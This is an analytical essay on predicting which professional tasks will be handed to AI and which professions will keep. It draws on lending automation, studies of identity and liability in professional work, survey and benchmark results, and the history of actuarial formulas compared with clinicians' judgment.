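# Predicting which professional functions will be delegated to AI and which will be defended

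## Delegation, professions and defended functions

Delegation, in the study of professional work, means letting a machine perform a task that a professional used to perform. Susskind and Susskind (2018), in *The Future of the Professions*, count almost 48 million Americans who file their taxes with online software instead of a tax adviser, and describe how the Associated Press began using algorithms to write company earnings reports. People have kept other tasks for themselves long after machines could do them as well or better. Economists and sociologists have tried to explain the difference, which also interests forecasters because it bears on how much authority AI will have over loans, diagnoses and prison sentences.

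### What makes an occupation a profession

The Australian Council of Professions' *What is a Profession?* gives a typical definition of a profession as a disciplined group of people who follow ethical standards, whom the public accepts as having special knowledge from high-level education and training, and who use that knowledge in the interest of others. Professions usually also require a licence, so that only people who have passed a test of competence may practise, and regulate themselves, with members writing the code of conduct and disciplining colleagues who break it. Members also owe a duty to the individual client, so a defence lawyer has to take the client's side whatever the lawyer privately thinks of the case.

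Few occupations fit every part of this definition of a profession. Journalists need no licence in most countries, and pilots and traders answer mainly to outside regulators. The boundary between professions and other occupations is vague, and the same questions about machines arise on both sides of it.

Susskind and Susskind argue that professions exist because no one can know everything, so people with a legal or medical problem have to rely on someone who knows more. Under what they call the grand bargain, society gives professionals the right to provide certain services, often exclusively, and in return professionals maintain a body of expertise and apply it responsibly. Sociologists call a profession's resulting claim over a kind of problem its jurisdiction. The Susskinds also mention a less flattering reading, in which professions are cartels that keep competitors out. A profession that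 refuses to hand a task to a machine could therefore be protecting its clients or its income, and the two can look identical from the outside.

Members of a profession do many different tasks. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs, lists 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks, or about 18.5 tasks per occupation. Machines take over this work task by task, so software does some tasks, a less qualified person using software does others, and the professional keeps the rest and perhaps picks up new work. *The Economist* illustrated its review of the Susskinds' book with a robot in a lawyer's wig and a doctor's stethoscope, and the Susskinds object that no such robot will arrive to take a professional's place.

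Forecasters who divide a job into tasks may miss some of the most valuable work professionals do, which is noticing that the task in front of them is the wrong one. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on realistic assignments. In one of them, an urgent-care clinician asks for a read on the laboratory results before sending home a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a facial paralysis that usually passes. The chart also records neck pain after moving heavy furniture and slightly slurred speech. A competent colleague would stop the discharge until someone had ruled out a tear in an artery, which can cause a stroke, even though the clinician asked only about the laboratory results.

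### One loan at four levels

A machine can take a larger or smaller part in a task, such as deciding whether to lend an applicant money, and four levels of involvement are enough to describe most cases.

At level 1, the machine supplies information. Software fetches the applicant's credit history and calculates what share of monthly income would go to debt payments. A loan officer reads the figures and decides whether to approve the loan.

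At level 2 the machine recommends and a human decides. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) guarantees mortgages for rural households, and lenders run these applications through its Guaranteed Underwriting System. Within seconds, the program returns one of five recommendations, ranging from Accept to Ineligible. USDA's *Origination and Underwriting Overview* (2016, revised 2023) requires the lender's underwriter (the employee who judges whether the borrower will repay) to assess the loan by hand if the result is Refer. If it is Accept, the underwriter must still review the whole package, and the lender remains accountable. USDA tells lenders they should not approve or deny anyone solely on the program's risk assessment.

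At level 3 the machine decides, and a human can veto the decision or must sign it. A lender reaches this level when the software's approval takes effect unless an underwriter stops it, or when the only step left is the underwriter's sign-off, the act of taking formal responsibility. Levels 2 and 3 can be hard to tell apart. USDA, for example, requires only minimal documentation for most Accept loans. An underwriter who confirms each of them without thinking it through afresh has moved from level 2 to level 3, but the paperwork looks the same. A low rate of humans overriding the machine's recommendations is one clue that this has happened, though it could also mean that the recommendations are good.

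At level 4 the machine decides alone and humans check afterwards. The online lending company Upstart (2025) reported 428,056 loans in the third quarter of 2025, 91% of them fully automated. Upstart counts a loan as fully automated if the company required no human involvement from the first rate request to the payment of the money (or, for car loans, the signing of the agreement). The share was also 91% a year earlier, when the company made 188,149 loans, so the number of loans that involved its staff rose from roughly 17,000 to 39,000. Human work on a task can therefore increase even when most of the task is delegated, if volume grows fast enough.

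Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use five levels named after the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They describe a single agent at each level, keeping its model, tools and request fixed, to show that how independently a system acts is the developer's choice, separate from how capable the system is. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies the same idea to organisations and defines the permitted level by how much accountability the organisation is willing to assume. Under its scheme, a supervised agent may also act without approval where someone can reverse the action. Money already paid out is hard to get back, so a lender has some reason to keep a person at that step however good the software becomes.

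The level of delegation can also vary between cases of the same task. USDA's lenders rely on the program for strong applications and review doubtful ones manually.

### Why a person still does the task

Suppose a forecaster finds a professional doing some task by hand today. There are three possible reasons, and each implies a different future.

The obvious reason professionals keep a function is that machines cannot do it. *DAYJOB* recently tested this with 130 assignments that would take a professional an average of about 14 hours in healthcare and 17 in finance. Each comes with a short request, a pile of partly irrelevant files and a list of criteria for a competent result. On the September 2026 leaderboard, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, met every criterion in 24.7% of healthcare attempts and 23.9% of finance attempts. If meeting 90% of the criteria is enough, the figures rise to 62.4%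 and 58.3%. These higher figures probably overstate how often the work is usable, because the criteria carry equal weight and an attempt can pass while missing the most important one. In one finance task, someone has entered a share price quoted in South African cents as if it were in rand, which makes a position worth about $260,000 appear to be worth $26 million. A report that missed this error would be no use to the client, even if everything else in it were right.

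This reason stops applying as models improve, and lately they have been improving quickly. Claude Opus 5, an earlier model from the same developer, scored only 8.4% and 11.3% on the same test.

As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems can complete many professional assignments that take a person hours, though they still fail often on the longest and vaguest ones. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a top score of 75.5% on a test of multi-hour work in investment banking, corporate law and consulting. Models newer than those in *DAYJOB* are already out, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which leads the professional-work benchmark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

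A second possibility is that nobody has found the task worth automating. Li and colleagues model a firm that chooses how accurate an AI system to buy or build. In simplified form, the firm picks the accuracy *a* that minimises

C(a) + W × (1 − s(a))

where C(a) is the cost of a system with that accuracy, W is what the firm now pays people to do the task, and s(a) is the share of their time that the system saves. AI models improve with more data and computing power, but by less and less, so C(a) climbs steeply as accuracy nears perfection. At some point the next gain in accuracy costs more than the wages it saves. The firm stops there and keeps people for the remainder, even where full automation is technically possible. If the fixed cost alone exceeds the wages, the firm automates nothing.

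Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations, using a survey of 3,778 experts to set the accuracy each task needs. For firms acting individually, only about 11% of the pay that goes to these tasks was worth automating. That figure covers computer vision alone, and they expect it to be considerably larger once language models are included. It also rises sharply if one supplier builds a system and sells it to every firm with the same task. Price matters for general-purpose models too, and Kan and colleagues remark that many tasks already cannot justify paying for Claude Fable 5.2. People who keep a task because automating it is too expensive could lose it if prices fall or a vendor offers a suitable system.

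The remaining possibility is a defended function, a task that stays at a lower level of delegation by rule, contract or habit although machines match professionals at it in tests. Both conditions are needed, because people may also keep a task when machines can't do it or when nobody has bothered to automate it.

USDA's loan rule comes close, since the department describes automated underwriting as efficient, consistent, objective and accurate compared with manual methods and still reserves the decision for a human. But it also notes that its program cannot judge how dependable an applicant's income is, which is a limit on the program's capability. Upstart's record does not settle the matter, because its average loan in that quarter was about $6,700, far smaller than a typical mortgage. So the underwriter's role seems to rest partly on what the program cannot do and partly on a decision about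 who should answer for the loan. Such mixed cases are common, I would guess more common than pure ones, and a better program would remove only one of the two reasons.

Surveys can separate the two kinds of objection by asking people to imagine a better AI. Simon Friis and James Riley did this with 2,357 US adults, in a study summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each participant rated a sample from 940 occupations twice, first with AI as it was in 2025 and then with an AI that outperformed people at lower cost. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%, but opposition did not change for a small group that included clergy, childcare workers and therapists. The respondents were members of the public judging whole occupations in a thought experiment, so the results suggest where defended functions might appear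 but do not prove that any exist. Studies of workers, reviewed in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026), often find them willing to hand over repetitive digital work while wanting to keep judgment and dealings with other people, even where AI could take part.

Many forecasts mistake a defended function for a task that machines cannot do. Professionals encourage the mistake when they say that their work needs judgment, which no machine has. Susskind and Susskind call the underlying error the AI Fallacy, the belief that a machine can match an expert only by copying how the expert thinks. They admit making it themselves in the 1980s, when they thought a computer could not beat the best chess players because those players could not explain their own moves. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining up to 330 million moves a second. A forecaster who accepts the professionals'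 explanation will expect the task to be delegated as soon as the machine is good enough, and will be wrong if a licensing law reserves the task for professionals.

Li and colleagues point out that early research on AI and jobs mostly measured exposure, meaning whether a task could technically be automated. Exposure is a reasonable guide to what machines can do, but using it to forecast what people will delegate assumes that cost and permission won't prevent delegation. That assumption led to smaller errors when machines could do little professional work, because most of the work people still did themselves was work machines couldn't do. The errors are larger now that machines can do more of it.

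### Questions that a forecaster can score

No one could check an answer to "Will AI replace doctors?" because the question doesn't specify which of doctors' tasks it covers, whether the software would suggest diagnoses or issue them, or where and by when this would happen. Ten years from now, one person could point to doctors still working on hospital wards and another to scans that no doctor reads, and both could claim to have been right.

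Even a careful estimate of a whole occupation's automation risk is hard to check. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compares well-known 2017 estimates of each occupation's risk of computerisation with what happened to US occupations between 2019 and 2024. The comparison is useful, but occupations grow or shrink for many reasons besides automation, and an occupation can stay the same size while its members delegate half their tasks to machines.

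A usable forecasting question states which task, at what level, where and by when. One example is whether, by 31 December 2028, USDA will allow a lender to obtain a mortgage guarantee on an Accept recommendation that no human underwriter has reviewed. The task is approving a loan, the level is 4, the place is one federal program, and anyone can settle the question by reading the rules in force on that date. A medical version might ask whether, by the end of 2029, any public hospital in England will routinely send patients the results of chest X-rays that no clinician has read. "Routinely" still needs a number, because otherwise people could disagree about whether a three-week pilot counts.

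Upstart's 91% counts only loans that the company made, so it doesn't show how many refusals a person looked at. A forecaster who wrote "91% of lending decisions" into a question would be including refusals, which the figure leaves out.

Once the question is fixed, the forecaster gives a probability. A common scoring rule squares the difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not.

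The three reasons then become three factors. If nobody delegates a task before machines can do it and it is worth the money, the chance of delegation by a given date is

P(able) × P(worth it, if able) × P(allowed, if able and worth it)

For a task that a profession guards closely, the three probabilities might be 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2 (invented figures), which multiply to about 0.17. A forecaster who considered only whether AI could do the task would predict delegation with a probability of 0.95. If the task stayed with humans, that forecast would have a squared error of about 0.90, compared with 0.03 for the product.

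## Explanations of why professions give up some tasks and keep others

A forecaster needs some basis for estimating the last factor in that product, the chance that people will allow the delegation. Economists, sociologists, psychologists and lawyers offer different explanations of why professions give up some tasks and keep others.

A hypothetical tax adviser has three tasks. She fills in a client's forms, chooses a tax position where the rules allow more than one reading (such as whether a spare bedroom counts as an office), and then signs the return, which makes her answerable for it. Software can fill in the forms and suggest a position. Five explanations lead to different guesses about which tasks she will keep and what would make her give them up.

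| Explanation | Task she keeps | What would lead her to give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Task properties | Choosing the position | A quick way to check the software's choice |
| Jurisdiction | Choosing the position | Software that stays under her profession's control |
| Identity | Whichever task she thinks makes her a tax adviser | Other work that gives her the same pride |
| Liability | Signing the return | Someone else agreeing to pay for errors |
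| Client preference | Whatever the client wants a person for, probably the position | A discount large enough to change the client's mind |

All five explanations predict that a tax adviser will give up filling in forms, unless she takes pride in it. The tens of millions of Americans who file with software instead of an adviser are therefore poor evidence for any one explanation over the others. The tasks of choosing what position to take on a return and signing it are more informative.

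### Tasks that machines can do and people can check

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. They predicted that cheaper computers would take over routine tasks and increase the demand for people who solve problems and handle complex communication. They tested this by combining US government descriptions of what each job requires with data on who held those jobs from 1960 to 1998. Routine work began to decline in the 1970s, and the shift was concentrated in industries that were computerising quickly. In the 1960s, before computers spread, the shift was small and statistically insignificant. It also appeared among workers at every level of education, so a better-educated workforce can't be the main cause.

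Whether a task could be written as explicit rules was a good test of whether the software of the time could do it. Autor and colleagues gave driving through city traffic and reading handwriting on a cheque as examples of nonroutine tasks, because people do them without being able to explain how. Machines now do both, having learned from examples instead of explicit rules.

Later models include people's ability to check a machine's work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on scarce human time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) adds that someone must still specify what they want from a new kind of task, even if a test can check the result automatically.

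A small calculation shows how much checking matters. Suppose a worker checks everything the AI produces and redoes whatever it got wrong. Simplifying the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), delegation saves effort if

C_a + C_v < p × C_w

where C_a is the cost of using the AI, C_v the cost of checking its work, p the chance that the work is right, and C_w the cost of doing the task by hand.

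Suppose software is right 90% of the time on both forms and positions (all figures here are invented), and an adviser redoes by hand whatever it gets wrong. A set of forms takes her 60 minutes by hand, so using the software saves her 54 minutes of that work on average. Running it takes 2 minutes and checking the result against the client's papers takes 5, so she delegates the forms. A position takes her 300 minutes to work out, so the software would save her 270 on average. But if checking its choice means rereading the same statutes and rulings for 280 minutes, delegating would take 282 minutes, and she does the work herself. If a better tool cut the checking to an hour, she would delegate the position too.

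If this explanation is right, the boundary between the tasks professions keep and those they give up moves whenever checking becomes easier, at about the same time in every country and regardless of what the professional association thinks. The explanation gives no reason for professions to keep the task of signing, since a signature takes only a second.

Ratings of what AI can do fit the pattern. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) used AI models to rate tasks. By these ratings, agents could carry out a substantial part of every task that accounting associates do, and could finish just over a third of the tasks without a human step. Clerical work scored highest for full delegation because it is digital, has a clear goal, and ends with someone else accepting the result. However, the ratings measure exposure to AI rather than actual delegation.

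High checking costs may also protect tasks less than the calculation implies, since firms can skip the checking. Catalini and colleagues describe a "Runaway Risk Zone" of tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, where competition pushes firms to use the output unchecked. For example, an adviser who spends 280 minutes checking a position may lose clients to one who doesn't check.

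### Work that a profession has to defend from rivals

The sociologist Andrew Abbott developed the theory of jurisdiction in *The System of Professions* (1988), which describes professional work as diagnosing a problem, reasoning about it and treating it. A profession's claim to a task is strongest when the task requires reasoning. If a clerk or a set of instructions can do the job, it is hard to argue that only a licensed expert should. Professions therefore let routine work go to assistants and machines but defend diagnosis and judgment.

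Professions defend their work mainly against one another. Abbott (1998), in *Professionalism and the Future of Librarianship*, calls the system of professions "a world of pushing and shoving". When the United States introduced its income tax, lawyers and accountants fought in the tax court over who could advise clients on it, and the dispute ended in a draw in the 1920s. Around the same time, bankers' title insurance companies were taking over lawyers' work of guaranteeing property ownership.

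Machines and printed tools had been a minor threat by comparison. People have used standard forms to avoid paying lawyers for centuries, and calculating machines have replaced workers since the late nineteenth century. Abbott thought such tools had mostly taken over the dullest work and that experts often controlled them, as lawyers controlled their citation system and librarians their reference works.

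Tax advisers can be expected to accept a program that only licensed advisers can use, and to oppose the same program if its developer sells it directly to clients. The task model doesn't explain this difference, because the program is equally accurate and takes the same time to check in both cases.

Abbott's account of machines has held up less well than his account of rivals. He wrote that no automated method could yet extract and summarise information across large collections of text, and that such methods would transform scholarship and librarianship if they arrived. These methods now exist, so professions can no longer count on machines to take over only the boring tasks.

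He also considered organisations a bigger threat to professions than machines, partly because people outside the profession often control them. An adviser employed by a large firm may have strong views on whether software should choose positions, but her employer decides. Jurisdiction probably protects work best where members of the profession own the firms or write the licensing rules.

### Tasks tied to self-image

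Psychologists start from the individual adviser. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (Selenko, Bankins and colleagues, 2022) proposes a functional-identity framework, which considers both how AI changes people's tasks and how people see themselves at work. AI can support tasks, replace them or create new ones. People's view of themselves at work gives them self-esteem, a sense of belonging, continuity over time and recognition from colleagues. Selenko and colleagues argue that people protect themselves when a change threatens these things, and adapt more easily when it brings them closer to the worker they want to be.

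An adviser who sees herself as a strategist might be pleased to lose the forms, while a colleague who takes pride in error-free returns might be upset. The reaction also depends on how fast the change comes, whether staff have a say in it, and whether they have time to learn a new role. A loan consultant who suddenly loses lending decisions faces a harder adjustment than one who helps redesign the job.

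Under this explanation, two tax advisers with the same software, employer, clients and legal duties could keep different tasks. The tasks each one keeps should match what she has said makes her a tax adviser. The other four explanations give no reason to expect that match.

A serious objection is that identity may explain how people feel about delegation better than it explains which tasks they keep. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) describes AI taking over the core of practitioners' work even though this threatened their identity. They felt a loss of authorship and pride, and one asked, "Can I stand behind it once it has made it?"

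Professionals may take little comfort in keeping the signature. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) quotes a practitioner who feared ending up "just there to sign off". If our adviser feels the same way, identity gives her a reason to defend the position but not the signature, whereas liability gives her a reason to defend only the signature.

### Someone to answer for mistakes

If the tax authority rejects a tax position, the client may owe penalties and will want someone else to pay them. Nobody can fine a program or take away its licence, so a person or a company has to be responsible for the position.

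Lawyers can delegate research to AI, but they are still responsible for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts how a New York court in 2023 sanctioned lawyers who had filed citations that a chatbot had made up. The following year the American Bar Association applied lawyers' existing duties, including competence and candour, to generative AI.

Liability gives the adviser a reason to keep signing and to do whatever checking she needs to sign safely, but she could let software do everything else. Liability is therefore a natural explanation for tasks at level 3, where the machine decides and a person must still sign.

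If the software company agreed to pay every penalty, the tax preparer should be willing to stop signing returns, even though the software, her profession and her clients were the same as before. Such offers may become common, since Catalini and colleagues expect insuring the results of automated work to become a valuable business as the work gets cheap. The law could also reassign responsibility. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering an AI system under a named individual who answers for it, and extending the profession's insurance and disciplinary rules to the system's work. One person could then be responsible for thousands of returns.

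Fear of liability can speed up delegation too. Courts in several countries have approved software that helps lawyers search documents for a case, and Australian practice notes state that courts will expect lawyers to use it in large document reviews. Once a tool is standard, lawyers risk liability by refusing to use it.

A signature doesn't prove that the signer could have caught a mistake. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, argues that a promise to pay for errors can help clients identify professionals who are good at catching them, because the promise costs those professionals less. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, also models how professionals keep this skill. In the model, people learn only from cases where the AI fails, so the more reliable the AI, the more cases they have to work through themselves to maintain the skill. With assumed AI failure rates of 30% for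 software development and 10% for radiology, the model estimates that developers need to work through 75% of cases and radiologists 92%. Few employers are likely to pay for that much practice, so I expect many professionals to keep signing after they have lost the skill to catch errors.

### Clients who want a person

Sometimes the professional would happily hand over a task, but the client objects. A tax client, for example, may want to talk through how much risk to take, or may trust the adviser.

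*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. It used 45 scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life, and each person judged one from every area. People were more willing to delegate travel and communication tasks than health or professional ones, and more willing when they expected to save money. In their written answers, many wanted AI to do much of the work while a person stayed involved or made the final decision.

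Of the five explanations, only client preference implies that the same adviser would choose positions by hand for one client and let software choose for the next just because the second client accepted a discount. A discount won't persuade everyone, since some people morally object to AI in certain occupations.

Clients can only insist on a person for work they know about. Most never learn who filled in the forms, and a firm that quietly lets software choose positions may hear no complaints. Clients also give up nothing by stating a preference in a survey, and one who says that a human should choose the position may feel differently on seeing the prices for a human and for software.

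### Separating income from identity

A financial adviser who refuses to let software choose investments could be protecting her self-image or her fees. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians with statistical formulas, listed fear of unemployment and threats to self-concept as separate reasons for resistance, but many studies can't distinguish between them. *A blessing and a curse* (Sartirana and Salvatore, 2025), a literature review, concludes that professionals welcome AI that removes low-value tasks and resist AI that they see purely as a way to cut costs. Cost-cutting threatens both their standing and their pay, so this finding doesn't show which of the two they are defending.

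Guaranteeing people's jobs and pay can help show how much of their resistance comes from worry about income. For example, a firm could ask 200 advisers to let software choose positions, and give a random half of them a contract that fixes their job and salary for ten years. If 60% refused without the contract and 45% refused with it (invented figures), worry about income would account for roughly 15 percentage points of the refusal rate.

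Identity wouldn't explain all of the other 45 points. Some advisers would refuse because they could still be sued, and others because they thought the software was bad. To rule out these reasons, the firm would have to take on the liability for both groups and show everyone good evidence that the software is accurate. Repeating the offer for several tasks would also help. If identity matters, refusals among the advisers with contracts should be concentrated in the tasks they had earlier named as central to being a tax adviser.

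Even a ten-year contract doesn't cover everything an adviser could lose financially, such as the reputation that would win her next job. A professional association might also oppose the software on behalf of future members who have no contract. The experiment can therefore only put a lower bound on the role of income, but that is still much more informative than asking people why they object.

Nobody seems to have run this experiment with real jobs. Wheeler and colleagues' survey is a rough substitute, because most of its scenarios concern things people do unpaid, such as finding recipes or booking travel. People who worried that AI would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less automation, even though they mostly had no wages to lose. This is some evidence that people have motives besides income for resisting automation, but it is weak evidence about professionals, because most of the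 scenarios weren't professional work.

### The danger of circular explanations

The identity explanation cannot predict which tasks a profession will keep if researchers decide which tasks define its identity only after seeing which ones people kept. If tax advisers let software choose tax positions, a defender of the explanation can say that this task was never central to their identity, which lies in looking after clients. If they refuse, the defender can say it was central all along.

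Asking the advisers afterwards wouldn't solve it, because people revise their view of themselves. *Where Does the Human End?* (2026) followed Chinese digital painters through five years of changing tools, and they repeatedly reconsidered which parts of the work they claimed as their own. A painter who gave up a step in the second year may sincerely report in the fifth that it never mattered much.

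The other explanations can also become circular if "routine" comes to mean whatever machines have taken over, or a profession's "core" comes to mean whatever it has kept. Autor and colleagues avoided this by measuring routine work from government job descriptions rather than from a list of tasks that computers had replaced.

A test of the identity explanation needs a similar independent measure. Researchers could ask advisers to rank their tasks by how central each is to their identity as tax advisers, publish the ranking before the software arrives, and a few years later have people who haven't seen it record who does each task. They would also have to measure how hard each task is to check, who is liable for it, what it pays and what clients want, because these factors often go together. Lawyers interviewed for *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) would not delegate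 final legal writing even if AI could produce strong drafts. They mentioned their personal responsibility, and one worried about losing a personal voice, so either liability or identity could explain the result.

The researchers would need to state in advance what evidence would count against their explanation. If advisers gave up their highest-ranked tasks as readily as their lowest-ranked ones, after allowing for the other measures, identity would not determine which tasks they give up.

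In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 developers at Microsoft to rate how much they identified with each task and, separately, how accountable they felt for it. The developers then described in their own words where they did and didn't want AI, and the researchers used three AI models to sort the answers by how much freedom they gave AI. Developers who identified more strongly with a task were less likely to let AI go ahead without their approval. Those who felt more accountable were less likely to let AI produce the work at all, even for them to approve.

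The accountability result fits poorly with the liability explanation, under which we would expect developers to delegate writing code but keep approving it. However, feeling accountable to colleagues is different from facing a lawsuit, and the liability explanation may apply better to tax returns than to code.

The identity effect is also modest. About 26% of answers allowed AI to proceed without approval. From that level, a one-standard-deviation rise in a developer's identification with a task would lower the chance to roughly 22%. The kind of task mattered more. Developers guarded mentoring and communication far more closely than coding. "Identity" in this study includes enjoying a task for its own sake, and someone can enjoy a task without thinking that it makes them a developer. The ratings and preferences also came from a single survey, so a developer who had already decided to keep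 a task might have rated it as more central for that reason. Following up with the same developers two years later to record what they had actually delegated would address this problem.

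## Actuarial tools in parole, psychology, bail and lending

Surveys like the one at Microsoft record which tasks people say they would delegate. The much longer history of actuarial prediction shows what professionals did when they had the choice. An actuarial tool is a formula or table that uses recorded facts about a person to estimate how likely an outcome is, based on what happened to similar people in the past. Psychologists, parole boards, judges and lenders have had such tools for decades, and lenders have delegated far more of the decision to them than the others have.

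### Counting the facts on a prisoner's record

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess of 3,000 paroled offenders from three prisons. Burgess took 21 facts about each one, such as age, type of crime and number of previous offences, and counted how many of them experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also assessed the prisoners' chances. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. The psychiatrists also left a sizeable share of cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for everyone.

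Burgess's count is a unit-weighted score, in which every factor adds one point. In an invented example, a parole board uses five factors: no earlier convictions, age over 30, a job before prison, a job waiting outside, and no breaches of prison rules. A prisoner with four of them scores 4. The board then looks up how earlier prisoners with 4 points did. If 80% of them completed parole, the prisoner's estimated chance of completing it is 80%.

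Giving every factor equal weight usually changes the result little, even though earlier convictions may matter twice as much as a job, because a prisoner who does well on one factor often does well on the rest. Grove and Meehl cite a large body of work in which equal weights, and even randomly chosen weights, did remarkably well. In their own review, formulas with properly estimated weights did better still, so the equal-weight count is simple but not the most accurate method.

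A crude count can beat an expert with a better rule if the expert applies the rule inconsistently. Imagine a psychiatrist whose rule of thumb would be right in 75% of cases if she followed it every time. In a fifth of cases, chosen at random, she does the opposite, perhaps because she is tired or because the prisoner reminds her of someone. She spoils a fifth of her right answers and accidentally corrects a fifth of her wrong ones, so her accuracy is

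0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

A count that is right 72% of the time beats her, although her rule is better than the count.

In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted an equation to each clinician's ratings to imitate how that clinician weighed the scores. All 29 equations predicted the actual diagnosis better than the clinicians they imitated. The gain was small, but it recurred in 15 studies of various prediction tasks.

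### Formulas against clinicians

Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals' predictions with those of formulas. The formula did at least as well in every one. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted freshmen's grades after interviewing each student and reading an eight-page form and several test results. An equation with two inputs, an aptitude test and the school record, was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

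In 1996, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies comparing formulas with clinicians, on subjects that included medical diagnosis, parole violation, bankruptcy and success in military training. They counted one method as better only if the difference was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% accuracy. Formulas were more accurate in 64 studies, clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in 64. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information used in the formula and more. Neither experience nor years of training made much difference, and the eight studies that favoured clinicians had no obvious feature in common.

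Grove and four colleagues published the full analysis in 2000, and its results were somewhat less favorable to formulas. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. The 1996 count works out at 47% and 6%, the figures in those ranges that best support Grove and Meehl's argument. Even at 33% and 16%, formulas did substantially better about twice as often as clinicians.

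Roughly half the studies were ties, which Grove and Meehl counted in the formula's favour because formulas are usually cheaper. Meehl had once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. The savings give taxpayers a good reason to prefer the formula, but a clinician who does as well as the formula loses no accuracy by ignoring it and doesn't pay for the conference.

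### The broken leg and other objections

Grove and Meehl answered 17 objections from clinicians. One popular objection was that a sensible professional uses both a formula and their own judgment. They replied that this is impossible when the two disagree. If the formula predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school still has to admit or reject her.

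Another objection was that statistics describe groups, while a clinician deals with one unique person. Grove and Meehl imagine a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette, choosing between a revolver with one live round and one with five. The odds would matter to him even though he would play only once.

A formula can use clinical impressions, although clinicians also objected that these impressions, which mattered most to them, could not go into an equation. A nurse's note that a patient is "withdrawn", for example, can be entered as a 1 or a 0. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, the researcher combined 30 ratings of each patient into a scale, and many of the ratings were fairly speculative psychiatric impressions. The scale correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff identified 52%. The staff's observations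 were evidently useful, but the scale combined them better. A clinic that adopted such a scale would still need people to observe patients, so it would delegate less of the work than its staff might fear.

The best-known objection came from Meehl himself. Suppose an equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but he has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone who knew this would ignore the equation. Clinicians argued that real patients often have such "broken legs", rare facts that no formula includes and that only a person would notice.

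Grove and Meehl agreed that a clinician should override a formula that predicts a cinema trip for someone in a hip cast, but they used arithmetic to show why overrides usually don't help. Suppose a formula gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no predictions right, and a clinician overrides it in 20 cases. If she is right in 12 of those, the formula was right in the other 8, so she finishes with 70 − 8 + 12 = 74 and beats it. If she is right in only 8, she finishes with 66. Clinicians rarely beat formulas in the studies, so their overrides can't usually be right more often than wrong. A hip cast is unusual because anyone can see it and everyone knows its effect, whereas a parole board member's feeling that a prisoner has changed is neither visible to others nor a well-understood guide to what the prisoner will do.

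Grove and Meehl pointed out that this arithmetic doesn't separate deliberate overrides from inconsistency. Some of the 20 disagreements are deliberate, while others occur only because the clinician is inconsistent, like the psychiatrist who was right 65% of the time, so the total could obscure some good overrides. They therefore suggested that clinicians follow the formula by default and override it only for very clear reasons, but in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether this works.

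I find one of Grove and Meehl's replies weaker than the rest. Clinicians said their job was to change what happens to a patient, and Grove and Meehl answered that choosing a treatment already involves predicting its effect. That is true, but most formulas make a different prediction. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses bail to explain the difference. A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to be rearrested if the judge releases him without bail. Some high-risk defendants would commit a crime unless the judge set bail, and others would commit one either way. Bail might even make things worse for some people. Two defendants with the same score can therefore call for different decisions, so a judge is right to treat the score as only part of the answer.

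### Why clinicians kept predicting

Grove and Meehl complained that, 66 years after Burgess, most professionals still relied on judgment. They suggested that one reason was fear of unemployment. If two social workers and a statistician could do the work of 20 people who write reports for sentencing judges, the other 18 would object. Another reason was professionals' self-concept. Senior partners in a law firm would be unhappy to learn that paralegals could predict appeal rulings as well as they could, even if their own jobs were guaranteed. Grove and Meehl also suggested that clinicians were attached to their theories, thought formulas dehumanised patients, and disliked the idea of computers beating people.

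They thought poor education was probably the biggest factor. They wrote that many psychologists had never heard of the controversy because their training put little value on scientific evidence.

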